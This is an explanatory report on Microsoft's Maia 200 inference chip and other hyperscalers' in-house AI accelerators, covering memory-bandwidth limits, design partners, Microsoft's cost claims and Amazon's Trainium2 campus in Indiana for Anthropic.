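# Microsoft's Maia 200 and the Effect of Cloud Companies' Own AI Chips on Nvidia in Early 2026

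## Why do Nvidia's largest customers also design their own chips?

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that most AI developers use to train and run their models. Its largest customers are the few companies that operate the biggest cloud data centres, chiefly Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers. Several of them also design their own AI chips. Google started in 2013, Amazon released its first in 2019, and Microsoft announced one in 2023 and launched its successor, Maia 200, in January 2026. Each can do work for which its owner might otherwise have bought a chip from Nvidia. In early 2026 (January to April), it was unclear how much business Nvidia had lost this way and whether it could keep charging prices far above its costs.

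### Arithmetic and memory

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which process numbers in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and sends the sums to the next layer. A large model has many billions of weights, so almost all the computing consists of multiplications and additions in a very regular pattern. An accelerator is a chip that does this kind of arithmetic fast but is much less flexible than an ordinary processor.

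*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes the layout of Google's first accelerator, the Tensor Processing Unit or TPU. The chip has 65,536 small units in a 256-by-256 grid, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the product to a running total. Control circuits fill only 2% of the chip, much less than in an ordinary processor or a graphics processing unit (GPU). Nvidia's accelerators are GPUs, which began as chips for drawing images and still run many other kinds of program. Shorter numbers save a lot of power and space. An 8-bit whole-number multiplication, for example, can take a sixth of the energy of a 16-bit floating-point one. Fewer bits also allow more operations per second, at lower precision, so chip makers quote separate speeds for the 8-bit and 4-bit number formats, FP8 and FP4.

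Training and inference place different demands on a chip. In training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the network for weeks and adjusts its weights to create the model. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and users expect a reply within seconds. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, divide inference into two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's entire prompt at once, which resembles training and keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token.

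Decode is the reason that arithmetic speed alone says little about a chip. The other quantity that counts is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to the processor. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule, the roofline model, by which the speed a chip can reach is at most

$$\min(P,\; B \times I)$$

where $P$ is its peak arithmetic speed, $B$ its memory bandwidth and $I$ the number of operations that the task performs on each byte it fetches.

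Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, can perform 4,614 trillion FP8 operations per second and read 7.37 trillion bytes per second from memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (2026). A task must therefore perform at least about 626 operations per byte read to use the chip fully. Decode for a single user performs two, one multiplication and one addition for each one-byte weight, so the chip reaches 15 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. Operators increase this by answering many users together, so that each weight fetched serves all of them, but it takes more than 300 simultaneous requests to fill the chip. Requests can't share the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far. Each request has its own, which the chip must reread for every token, and with long texts the cache can grow larger than the weights.

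Memory bandwidth already limited four of the six applications that Jouppi and colleagues ran on the first TPU, and they calculated that the faster memory of an Nvidia GPU of the same period would have tripled the TPU's working speed. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Today's data-centre accelerators mostly rely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. HBM is expensive, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the price of one ordinary kind of memory fell.

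### Adding up unlike chips

Accelerators differ so much in power that simply counting them is misleading. A common unit of comparison is the H100-equivalent, named after the Nvidia GPU that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI that estimates how many accelerators each company has shipped, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. By this measure, a million TPU v7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips count as about 670,000.

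H100-equivalents are based on chips' specifications on paper, and Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It ignores memory, so Nvidia's H200 counts the same as the H100, even though the main difference between them is that the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. This may matter little for training, which is more often limited by arithmetic, but it could matter a good deal for decode. A total in H100-equivalents is therefore best read as a rough measure of size.

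### How the customers became designers

Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell merchant chips, which any buyer can order. A company designs a custom chip, which the trade press also calls an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), an XPU or in-house silicon, for its own data centres. The company may rent out time on the chip to cloud customers, as Google and Amazon do, but traditionally does not sell the chip itself. A merchant chip has to suit thousands of buyers, whereas a company designing its own chip knows which models it will run and in what kind of building, so it can leave out features it doesn't need. According to Tech Brew (2025), custom chips appeal to companies because they run their specific tasks more cheaply and efficiently, though they also have drawbacks.

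Google's engineers had discussed building special chips since 2006, according to Jouppi and colleagues, but decided against it because the few programs that could use them ran practically for free on spare capacity. That changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, its speech-recognition networks would require it to double its data centres. The company set out to build an inference chip with ten times the performance of GPUs for the same cost, and had it working in its data centres within 15 months, by 2015. It kept buying ordinary GPUs for training, so it was both a customer of Nvidia and a designer of its own chips from the start of the programme.

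Google reported that its TPU ran the company's inference programs on average 15 to 30 times as fast as Nvidia's K80, a GPU then in the same data centres. Google ran the tests itself, with the K80's optional faster clock switched off, so the results are better evidence that the TPU suited Google's programs than that it beat GPUs in general.

Amazon got into chip design by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up, for $350 million in 2015, according to *Inside Amazon's stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025). Annapurna first made chips for the routine work of Amazon's cloud, such as storage and network traffic. Its first AI chip, Inferentia, came in 2019 and was for inference only. Trainium, for both training and inference, followed in 2020, by which time Google had been renting TPUs to cloud customers for two years. Microsoft confirmed in November 2023, after years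 of rumours, that it too was designing its own AI chips, The Next Platform reported. The chip it announced then, Maia 100, never ran production AI services at scale, according to Tom's Hardware, and was reportedly designed more for image processing than for generative AI. But in October 2026 Microsoft said that Maia chips would become its main hardware for running AI from 2027, according to *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (The Straits Times, 2026).

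The most obvious motive is cost. Nvidia's GPUs sold for up to $40,000 each when Goldman wrote, a large data centre needs tens of thousands of them, and a company with its own design avoids paying Nvidia's profit margin. A second source of chips also lets a hyperscaler keep expanding when Nvidia cannot deliver enough. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's Latest AI Chip to Reduce Reliance on Nvidia* (2026) described Maia 200 as partly an attempt to provide such an alternative. A credible substitute also gives a buyer more bargaining power, even if the buyer has not used it. SemiAnalysis, a chip-research newsletter, estimated that the competitive threat of TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% on its computing fleet before it had installed one.

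### From design to data centre

Hyperscalers rely on other companies to make their chips. The cloud company sets the architecture, including how many arithmetic units the chip has, how much memory it has and how it connects to other chips. A design partner then does the physical design, which turns the architecture into an exact layout of transistors and wires that a factory can print. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the chip and usually also does the advanced packaging, called CoWoS, which joins the processor and the HBM in one unit. The HBM itself comes from SK hynix, Samsung or Micron. The finished units are mounted on circuit boards and installed in servers, which go into racks in the data centre. Annapurna's co-founder Nafea Bshara told Goldman that new cutting-edge AI chips take 18 to 36 months to deliver, so a company has to guess what models will look like two or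 three years ahead.

TSMC makes and packages all four of the chips below. The other firms vary.

| Chip | Architecture | Physical design | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Google | Broadcom | Samsung (reportedly the larger share) and others |
| Trainium2 | Amazon (Annapurna Labs) | Marvell | Samsung |
| Trainium3 | Amazon (Annapurna Labs) | Alchip | SK hynix, Micron |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | Marvell, GUC | SK hynix (reportedly the only supplier) |

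The partner's share of the work also varies, and its profit varies with it. Epoch AI explains that Broadcom, an American chip company, does the physical design of the TPU and places the orders with TSMC, so Google in effect buys its own chip from Broadcom. Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) reported in April that the two companies had extended the arrangement through 2031. Amazon does more of the work itself. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, found two versions of Trainium3 in production. For one, the Taiwanese design firm Alchip owns the masks (the stencils TSMC uses to print the chip) and buys the components. For the other, which accounts for most of the volume, Annapurna owns the masks and buys the components, and Alchip receives a smaller fee.

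Press accounts conflict on some of these partnerships. The dispute over Trainium3 mattered financially to the American firm Marvell, because Amazon was its largest customer for custom accelerators. Barchart reported that in December 2025 an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research said Marvell had lost both Trainium3 and its successor to Alchip, and that Marvell's chief executive publicly denied having lost any orders. Patel and colleagues agree with the analyst about Trainium3. They write that Marvell took too long over Trainium2, had trouble with part of the chip's package, and then lost a contest with a different design. Their account is more convincing, though the denial may also be true, since Marvell could go on filling orders for Trainium2.

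Sources disagree about whether Google's second partner, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, worked on Ironwood. Peddie, writing before the chip was in general use, credited MediaTek with its input and output circuits, and Tom's Hardware also lists MediaTek as a co-developer. But Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* dates the end of Broadcom's exclusive role to the eighth generation, which Google announced in April 2026. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026) agrees, and gives as a reason that Broadcom also buys the HBM and adds 15% to 20% to its price. It therefore seems more likely that Broadcom was Google's only design partner for Ironwood. The two later accounts disagree about whether MediaTek's eighth-generation chip is the one for training or the one for inference, but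 neither chip was available to cloud customers in early 2026.

Reports about Maia are more consistent. The Next Platform (2025) and Tom's Hardware name Marvell as Microsoft's partner, and Futurum's *Microsoft's Maia 200 Signals the XPU Shift Toward Reinforcement Learning* adds GUC, a Taiwanese design house. The evidence for the memory supplier's identity is weaker. TrendForce's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Chip on TSMC 3nm* (2026) relays a South Korean newspaper report that cites unnamed industry sources.

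TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and the hyperscalers, whichever partner a hyperscaler picks. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware described TSMC's packaging lines as a tighter limit on output than its chip factories. It put Nvidia's share of the packaging capacity at about 60%, compared with 15% for Broadcom and all its customers combined. A hyperscaler that wants more of its own chips so it can rely less on Nvidia therefore has to compete with Nvidia for packaging.

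## What is Maia 200, and what did Microsoft claim for it?

Maia 200 is the second AI accelerator Microsoft has designed. Microsoft built it for inference and launched it on 26 January 2026. The first, Maia 100, codenamed Athena, came out in November 2023. SemiAnalysis expected at the time that Nvidia's GPUs would remain the basis of most of Microsoft's AI infrastructure in the medium term. Microsoft said it built Maia 100 to run AI workloads in its Azure cloud, but the chip never served users at scale, probably in part because its design predates the boom in large language models. The notes to *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200*, a Semi Doped podcast episode with an executive who oversees the chip's architecture, describe Maia 100 as "pre-GPT". Microsoft decided in 2022 and 2023 to design Maia 200 for inference.

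Microsoft announced its second chip 26 months after the first. In SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's next-gen Maia 200 chip promises massive performance boost for AI workloads* (2026), Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller put the gap at three years and called it a long time to wait. He thought the specifications made up for the delay, and that Microsoft now had to show it could release a new chip every year, as Nvidia and Google do. If the main decisions date from 2022 and 2023, the project took about three years or more, at or beyond the top of the usual range of 18 to 36 months.

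The launch post, Microsoft's *Maia 200*, gives the main specifications. A petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| Feature | Maia 200 | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC, 3-nanometre | How many transistors fit on the chip, and how much power they use |
| Transistors | Over 140 billion | Room for arithmetic units and on-chip memory |
| Peak speed in FP4 | Over 10 petaFLOPS | Arithmetic on 4-bit numbers |
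| Peak speed in FP8 | Over 5 petaFLOPS | Arithmetic on 8-bit numbers |
| HBM (type HBM3e) | 216 GB | How large a model, and how many users' caches, one chip can hold |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | How fast the chip can fetch weights |
| On-chip memory | 272 MB | How much data the chip can keep beside its arithmetic units |
| Power | 750 watts | Electricity and cooling |

### How memory limits the speed of a reply

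Suppose that a model's weights fill 100 GB, that one Maia 200 holds them all, and that the model uses every weight for every token. To produce one token, the chip must read the whole 100 GB from HBM, which takes

$$\frac{100\ \text{GB}}{7{,}000\ \text{GB per second}} \approx 14.3\ \text{milliseconds}$$

A single user can therefore receive at most about 70 tokens per second. If each weight occupies one byte, the chip has to perform 200 billion arithmetic operations per token, which takes only 0.04 milliseconds at 5 petaFLOPS. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic units would save 0.02 of the 14.3 milliseconds that each token takes.

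When a chip answers many users together, which is called batching, each read of the weights serves all of them, but the chip must also read a separate key-value cache for each user. The table below assumes a 1 GB cache per user, a round number for illustration, and counts only the time spent reading memory.

| Users served together | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip |
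|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 GB | 14.4 ms | 69 | 69 |
| 10 | 110 GB | 15.7 ms | 64 | 640 |
| 50 | 150 GB | 21.4 ms | 47 | 2,300 |
| 116 | 216 GB | 30.9 ms | 32 | 3,800 |

With 116 users, the memory is full. The chip then produces about 54 times as many tokens as it did for one user, at nearly the same cost, but each user's reply arrives at about half the speed. Multiplying by the weights takes under 5 of the 31 milliseconds, so the chip still spends most of its time waiting for memory. In this example, output would increase with more memory but not with faster arithmetic.

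How far down the table to go depends on the product. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) describes how different services make different trade-offs between cost, speed and accuracy. An assistant needs to reply quickly because someone is waiting, whereas a job that summarises thousands of documents overnight can run in large batches.

Shorter numbers help with memory too. If the same model stores its weights in 4 bits instead of 8, they fill 50 GB, the chip reads them in about 7 milliseconds, and another 50 GB is free for caches. Maia 200 can keep weights in a short format and convert them to a longer one as they reach the arithmetic units, so a 4-bit model reduces memory traffic even if the multiplication uses 8 bits. Dighe and Levin cite industry results in which FP4 models remained accurate, but they report no accuracy tests of their own on Maia 200.

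The tradeoff is much lower speed on longer number formats. According to Dighe and Levin, the chip runs FP4 twice as fast as FP8 and eight times as fast as BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, so its BF16 speed is about 1.3 petaFLOPS, a quarter of its FP8 speed. This would poorly suit a company that wanted one chip for both training and inference. Dighe said on the podcast that a chip for both uses, or one built for the highest peak speed, would have looked very different and drawn more power.

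The 272 MB of on-chip memory is much faster to reach than HBM but has only about 1/800 of its capacity, so it cannot hold the weights of a large model. It holds data that the chip would otherwise send out to HBM and fetch back, such as the partial results of a multiplication. Dighe and Levin explain that the chip consists of many small units called tiles, each with its own arithmetic circuits and memory, and that groups of tiles share a further pool. Software controls where data is kept. The chip can also read a block of data from HBM once and send copies to several groups, instead of reading it again for each. Every weight still has to come from HBM at least once per token, so these features do not shorten the 14 milliseconds in the example, but they keep other traffic from adding to that time.

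Andrew Wall, the general manager of the Maia programme, told Techzine in March that the chip sits between a GPU and more specialised inference chips, such as those of Groq and Cerebras. Microsoft wanted to speed up the operations it knew it would need while keeping the chip flexible enough to run models that did not yet exist. Techzine considered this risky because the chip would neither challenge GPUs in training nor run the language models of 2026 as efficiently as possible.

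### From four chips to 6,144

Some models don't fit in 216 GB, and others fit but run too slowly on one chip. Operators then divide each layer's weights among several chips. With the 100 GB model spread over four Maia 200s, each chip reads only 25 GB per token, which takes 3.6 milliseconds. But each chip computes only part of each layer's result, and the four have to exchange and combine their parts before starting the next layer, so a slow connection between them would use up the time saved.

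Microsoft therefore mounts four chips in each tray and wires each one directly to the other three. Dighe and Levin argue that many rival systems send even this local traffic through external switches, which adds delay, power and cabling. Traffic that leaves the tray travels over Ethernet, the standard used in ordinary data-centre networks, through switches that Microsoft can buy from several suppliers. The chip's built-in network controller moves 1.4 TB per second in each direction, a fifth of the rate at which the chip reads its HBM.

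The network is designed to join up to 6,144 chips, or 1,536 trays, but Microsoft did not say that it had built a cluster of that size. Dighe and Levin justify the cheaper switched part of the network by arguing that inference requires only moderate coordination between distant chips, whereas in training every chip may have to exchange data with all the others. The trays use the same racks and power supply as Azure's GPU servers and can run in air-cooled or liquid-cooled buildings, so Microsoft can install them in older data centres.

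### The comparison with Amazon and Google

Microsoft called Maia 200 the most powerful chip that any hyperscaler had designed for itself. It claimed three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium3 and more FP8 performance than Google's TPU v7, and published a table of the three chips' peak specifications. SiliconANGLE reported the FP4 claim as a result on "certain popular AI benchmarks", but Microsoft's table contains no benchmarks. Waters (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200* that Microsoft did not provide full test configurations for the comparisons.

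Maia 200's peak speed advantage over Trainium3 is smaller in FP8 than the threefold advantage Microsoft claims in FP4. Neowin's *Microsoft announces Maia 200, its 2nd-gen AI accelerator for cost-efficient inference* reports that Microsoft's table shows nearly twice the FP8 performance of Trainium3 and about 10% more than TPU v7. The advantage over Trainium3 is smaller in FP8 because Maia 200 gains more speed from switching to 4-bit numbers. NAND Research's *Microsoft Azure Maia 200* puts the chip's FP4 speed at 10.15 petaFLOPS, and its FP8 speed is half that, about 5.1. By Microsoft's ratios, Trainium3 would then reach a little over 2.5 petaFLOPS in FP8 and about 3.4 in FP4, a gain of a third at most, and less if Microsoft rounded the threefold figure down.

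Microsoft compared Maia 200 with Google's TPU v7 only in FP8, most likely because TPU v7 has no faster 4-bit mode. If so, an FP4 comparison would have favoured Maia 200 even more. Maia 200's 10% lead in arithmetic speed helps more in prefill than in decode, where it makes very little difference. Memory bandwidth matters more in decode, and Google's chip has slightly more of it. TPU v7 reads 7.37 TB per second, against 7 for Maia 200, so it would read the 100 GB of weights in 13.6 milliseconds instead of 14.3.

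The table left out Nvidia. Microsoft limited its claim to chips designed by hyperscalers, which avoided a comparison between Maia 200 and the GPUs it would most likely have bought instead. A lead over Amazon's Trainium3 is useful in competing with Amazon for cloud customers, but it doesn't show whether Microsoft could do without Nvidia. Techzine compared Maia 200 with Nvidia's Blackwell GPU and found that Maia 200 has more on-chip memory, 272 MB against 192 MB, but this doesn't establish which chip produces more tokens.

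### The claim of 30% better performance per dollar

Microsoft's claim about cost bears more directly on Nvidia. The company said Maia 200 delivered 30% better performance per dollar than the latest generation of hardware in its fleet. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as many tokens, each token costs about 23% less (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77).

Microsoft's wording of the claim varied. On its earnings call two days after the launch, Microsoft (2026) claimed more than 30% "improved TCO" (total cost of ownership, the full cost of buying, housing and running the hardware). Cutting that cost by 30% for the same work would give 43% more performance per dollar, a bigger claim than the launch post's. In April Microsoft claimed over 30% more tokens per dollar, which agrees with the launch post, so "improved TCO" was probably loose phrasing.

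Microsoft did not name the hardware it used for comparison. Its fleet included GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and Microsoft probably meant the newest of these in service at Azure, which may not have been the newest on sale. SiliconANGLE reported the figure as an improvement on the original Maia chip, but a little-used chip from 2023 seems unlikely to count as the latest generation in the fleet.

The test conditions matter as much as the baseline. In the example above, batch size alone changed the number of tokens a chip produced for almost the same cost by a factor of 54. A fair comparison needs the same model, similar prompts and the same minimum speed for each user on both systems, and Microsoft published none of these details. NAND Research labels the 30% figure as the vendor's claim.

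The result also depends on how long the chips last. Wall expected Maia 200 to remain useful for four or five years, but Techzine doubted that any current AI chip would. Spreading the purchase price over five years instead of four lowers the annual charge for it by 20%, nearly as much as the saving Microsoft claimed.

Even so, the claim is plausible. Because Microsoft does not pay Nvidia's profit margin on Maia 200, the chip could be slower than the GPU it replaces and still produce cheaper tokens. The 30% is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft had matched Nvidia's engineering, and Nvidia could in principle cancel the advantage by lowering its prices.

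### Where the chip ran in early 2026

The first Maia 200s went to Microsoft's data centres near Des Moines, Iowa. Microsoft said on launch day that the chip was deployed there, while Bloomberg reported that it was still on its way, so the installation was probably in progress. A site near Phoenix, Arizona, was next, and both were live by the April earnings call.

Microsoft planned to run several models on the chip, including GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest. It would offer them through Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, and Foundry, a service that lets businesses build on AI models. Its Superintelligence team would also use the chip to generate synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is trained to favor the approaches that scored well. Both are used in training, but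 most of the computing they need can be inference, because a model must first generate the text and the attempts. An inference chip can therefore do some of the work of developing a model even if it is poorly suited to training.

Microsoft did not disclose how many Maia 200s it had made or installed, or when Azure customers could rent them, so it was unclear how much business the chip had taken from Nvidia. Outside developers could only sign up to preview the software kit. A business that used GPT-5.2 through Foundry might have had its requests answered by a Maia 200 without knowing it. Wall told Techzine that this was intentional, and that Azure would pick suitable hardware for each job and few customers would think about the chip. This lets Microsoft replace GPUs gradually without persuading customers to switch, but it also means that demand for Copilot or Foundry can't be taken as evidence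 of demand for Maia.

Microsoft presented the chip as an addition to Nvidia's. On the January call its chief executive, Satya Nadella, listed Nvidia, AMD and Maia as sources of Azure's accelerators and said the combination gave the best performance, cost and supply. ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* likewise described the Maia family as a supplement to the other two companies' chips, though it predicted that a growing share of Microsoft's core work would move to Maia. In July Microsoft (2026) said it would be among the first cloud companies to install Nvidia's and AMD's next large systems, Vera Rubin and Helios.

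### What became of Maia by late 2026

The most promising outside customer was Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which was short of computing capacity and already used Amazon's and Google's chips. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic was in talks to use Maia 200 but had not reached a deal, and that Microsoft still had not offered the chip to customers through Azure. According to Techzine, the talks were at an early stage and Anthropic expected to contribute to the design of the next Maia. Because Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, it would be a more demanding judge of Maia 200 than Microsoft's own product teams, so a deal would have been the first real outside evidence for Microsoft's cost claims.

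In July, Microsoft said it was running both OpenAI's models and its own MAI models on Maia 200. It said that it was designing the MAI models together with its chips, and that they delivered 40% better performance per watt on Maia 200. The Straits Times reported that by October the chip was in use in the United States, Europe and Australia.

Press reports in August described uptake of Maia 200 as slow and put production so far at tens of thousands of chips. By peak FP8 speed, one Maia 200 equals roughly 2.5 H100s, so even 90,000 of them would equal about 230,000 H100s, a tenth of what a million of Google's TPU v7s would provide. Maia 200 therefore cannot have replaced more than a small part of what Microsoft would otherwise have bought from Nvidia in early 2026.

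In October 2026, Microsoft announced a successor, Maia 300, for launch in 2027. The company said that Maia 300 would do 40% more AI work than leading systems with the same electricity, and more than twice as much as Maia 200. It also said that Maia 200 delivered up to 1.7 times the output per watt of leading GPU-based systems on AI features in Teams and Copilot. These statements can't all refer to the same rivals and the same work. If Maia 300 is 1.4 times as efficient as the leading systems and more than twice as efficient as Maia 200, then Maia 200 reaches less than 0.7 of their efficiency. The Maia 300 figure may refer to newer GPUs, or the "up to 1.7" to a few tasks that suit Maia 200 especially well. Practitioners also questioned the announcement's headline efficiency claim, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions*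 (2026).

The planned number of chips grew quickly. In August, The Next Web's *Microsoft is ordering 300,000+ Maia 300 AI chips from TSMC* (2026) relayed a report that Microsoft was negotiating for capacity to make more than 300,000 in 2027. Two months later, Microsoft said it might deploy more than a million that year to support its internal AI services, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Plans Huge Deployment Of Its Own AI Chips* (2026). The Next Web had described a million chips as a longer-term goal that a component shortage could prevent Microsoft from reaching.

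## What did Amazon build for Anthropic in Indiana?

Amazon built a group of data centres near New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana, filled them with its own Trainium2 chips and rented the computing capacity to Anthropic. The campus is the largest known part of Project Rainier, a programme that supplies Anthropic from sites in several states. By October 2025, three months before Microsoft launched Maia 200, nearly half a million Trainium2 chips were running there. Anthropic was therefore already running Claude on Amazon's chips on a very large scale when Microsoft was just starting to put GPT-5.2 on Maia.

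### The campus

Amazon started clearing the land in February 2024 and broke ground in September. Seven buildings were open thirteen months later. Amazon planned another 23, which would bring the site to more than 2.2 gigawatts, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS opens $11B Project Rainier data center campus built for Anthropic* (2025). That is about as much power as two large nuclear reactors produce.

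Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, updated in October 2026, tracks the construction using satellite images, permits and company statements. Satellite images can't show whether servers are switched on, so the estimates mostly assume that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. One check on this method came in October 2025, when Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. The estimate for the first seven buildings is about 450,000.

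| Running from about | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| March 2028 (projected) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 |

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. That exclusion may explain why the projected total is below 2.2 gigawatts. The overheads should be fairly small, because Amazon cools the servers mostly with outside air. Amazon expected to use no cooling water there from October to March, and to need it for only a few hours a day in the warmer months.

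By August 2026, Microsoft had made only tens of thousands of Maia 200s. Even 90,000 of them would provide only about half the computing power the campus had in January.

The table's October 2026 total probably includes some Trainium3 chips, although Epoch AI lists the site's chip as Trainium2. Its estimates work out to about 0.75 H100-equivalents per kilowatt up to building 16, but 1.04 for buildings 17 and 18. That is the same ratio as for buildings 19 to 32, where Epoch assumes that Amazon will install the newer Trainium3. The 2028 date in the table is also uncertain. Epoch reached it by adding 22 months, the time the first 16 buildings took, to May 2026, when it says foundations for the new buildings were visible. But in its notes on a June 2026 image, Epoch describes the same land as bare, with no foundations.

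Estimates of the site's cost differ. SiliconANGLE called it an $11 billion campus, whereas Epoch AI puts the first seven buildings at $15.1 billion and the site in October 2026 at $39.3 billion. All of Epoch's cost figures come to about $38 million per megawatt, so Epoch seems to have multiplied the site's power by a fixed rate. If that rate is based on data centres full of Nvidia GPUs, it is too high for a company that uses its own chips.

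### From one chip to a cluster

A Trainium2 consists of two processor dies and four stacks of HBM on a shared base that carries data between them. Together, the processor dies contain eight cores, each with four kinds of circuit. One does the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of a neural network's computation. The second does simpler calculations on single numbers, the third does them on many numbers at once, and the fourth runs code that developers write themselves. The chip has about two-thirds the peak 8-bit speed of an H100 and a similar amount of memory.

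No single Trainium2 chip can hold a large model, so the connections between chips matter a great deal. Amazon puts 16 chips in a server and joins four servers into a 64-chip unit called an UltraServer. Inside the UltraServer, the chips exchange data over NeuronLink, Amazon's own high-speed connection. A slower network, Elastic Fabric Adapter, joins many UltraServers into a cluster, both within and between buildings.

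Maia 200 has a similar two-level layout, but its fastest connections link only four chips. Chips that share a model's layers exchange results constantly, so it helps to keep them all on the fast connections. At 96 GB per chip, an UltraServer has about 6,100 GB of memory, about 60 times the size of the 100 GB model in the earlier example. It can hold a far larger model and many users' caches without sending each layer's results over the slower network.

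Amazon described Project Rainier as tens of thousands of UltraServers. Half a million chips would fill only about 7,800 UltraServers, and a million chips would fill about 15,600, so the description fits Amazon's plans better than what it had installed in October 2025.

*AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic used most of the chips for inference. In the evening it moved some of them to training runs, which it paused when demand rose again during the day. A chip costs its owner nearly as much when idle as when busy, so training during quiet hours makes each chip more valuable. Maia 200 would be less suited to this arrangement because its 16-bit arithmetic is slow.

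In October 2026, Chen and Patel wrote in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that Trainium had historically been great for inference but a poor fit for research training, where developers keep changing a model's design and need software that supports many kinds of operation. By then Anthropic was using Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve Claude and, as Microsoft planned to do with Maia, to generate attempts for reinforcement learning.

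### How many Trainium2 chips were there?

Published counts range from about 320,000 to 2.5 million, largely because they cover different things.

| Date | Trainium2 chips | What the number covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 | Chips running at New Carlisle | Amazon |
| October 2025 | 1 million | Chips running Claude, in Indiana, Pennsylvania and Mississippi | Albergotti |
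| End of 2025 | About 714,000 | Chips at New Carlisle | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | About 320,000 | Chips at Madison, Mississippi | Epoch AI |
| 5 February 2026 | Over 1.4 million | All chips that had "landed", for every customer | Amazon |

The figure of one million chips is the easiest to misread. SiliconANGLE reported that the Indiana campus would have a million chips by the end of 2025. Amazon used the figure for all the chips running Claude, at any location, and contradicted itself about the date. It wrote in the summary of its announcement that Claude was already running on more than a million chips, but in the main text that it expected this by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI's figures, the New Carlisle campus did not reach a million chips until about March 2026.

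Amazon engineer Ron Diamant also told Albergotti that Rainier could perform 1,300 exaflops, or 1,300 billion billion operations per second. Divided among a million chips, this is 1.3 petaflops each, which is the peak 8-bit speed of a Trainium2. Diamant's figure is therefore the million-chip count multiplied by that speed, so it isn't separate evidence for the count.

Before Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, outsiders had to estimate the number from the sites they could see. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated 2.5 million. A month later, Amazon (2026) reported 1.4 million, and Epoch adopted that number in place of its first estimate, which had been about 1.8 times as high.

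The method shows how such an error arises. Epoch AI began with the two large Rainier sites, which had about 1.03 million chips between them. It assumed that these made up 70% to 85% of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and that Anthropic used 60% to 90% of all the Trainium2 chips Amazon had. With the middle of each range, the total is

$$\frac{1.03\ \text{million}}{0.775 \times 0.75} \approx 1.8\ \text{million}$$

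Epoch's current published calculation gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Satellite images support the numerator, but the two shares in the denominator are largely guesses, and if either is too low, the total will be too high. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million is near the bottom of that range.

Counting the chips as they left the factory would have worked better in this case. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging plans to forecast that Amazon would get about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was four times that of 2024, which implies about 275,000 chips in 2024 and a total of just under 1.4 million over the two years. The match may be partly luck, since TSMC packages chips some time before Amazon receives them.

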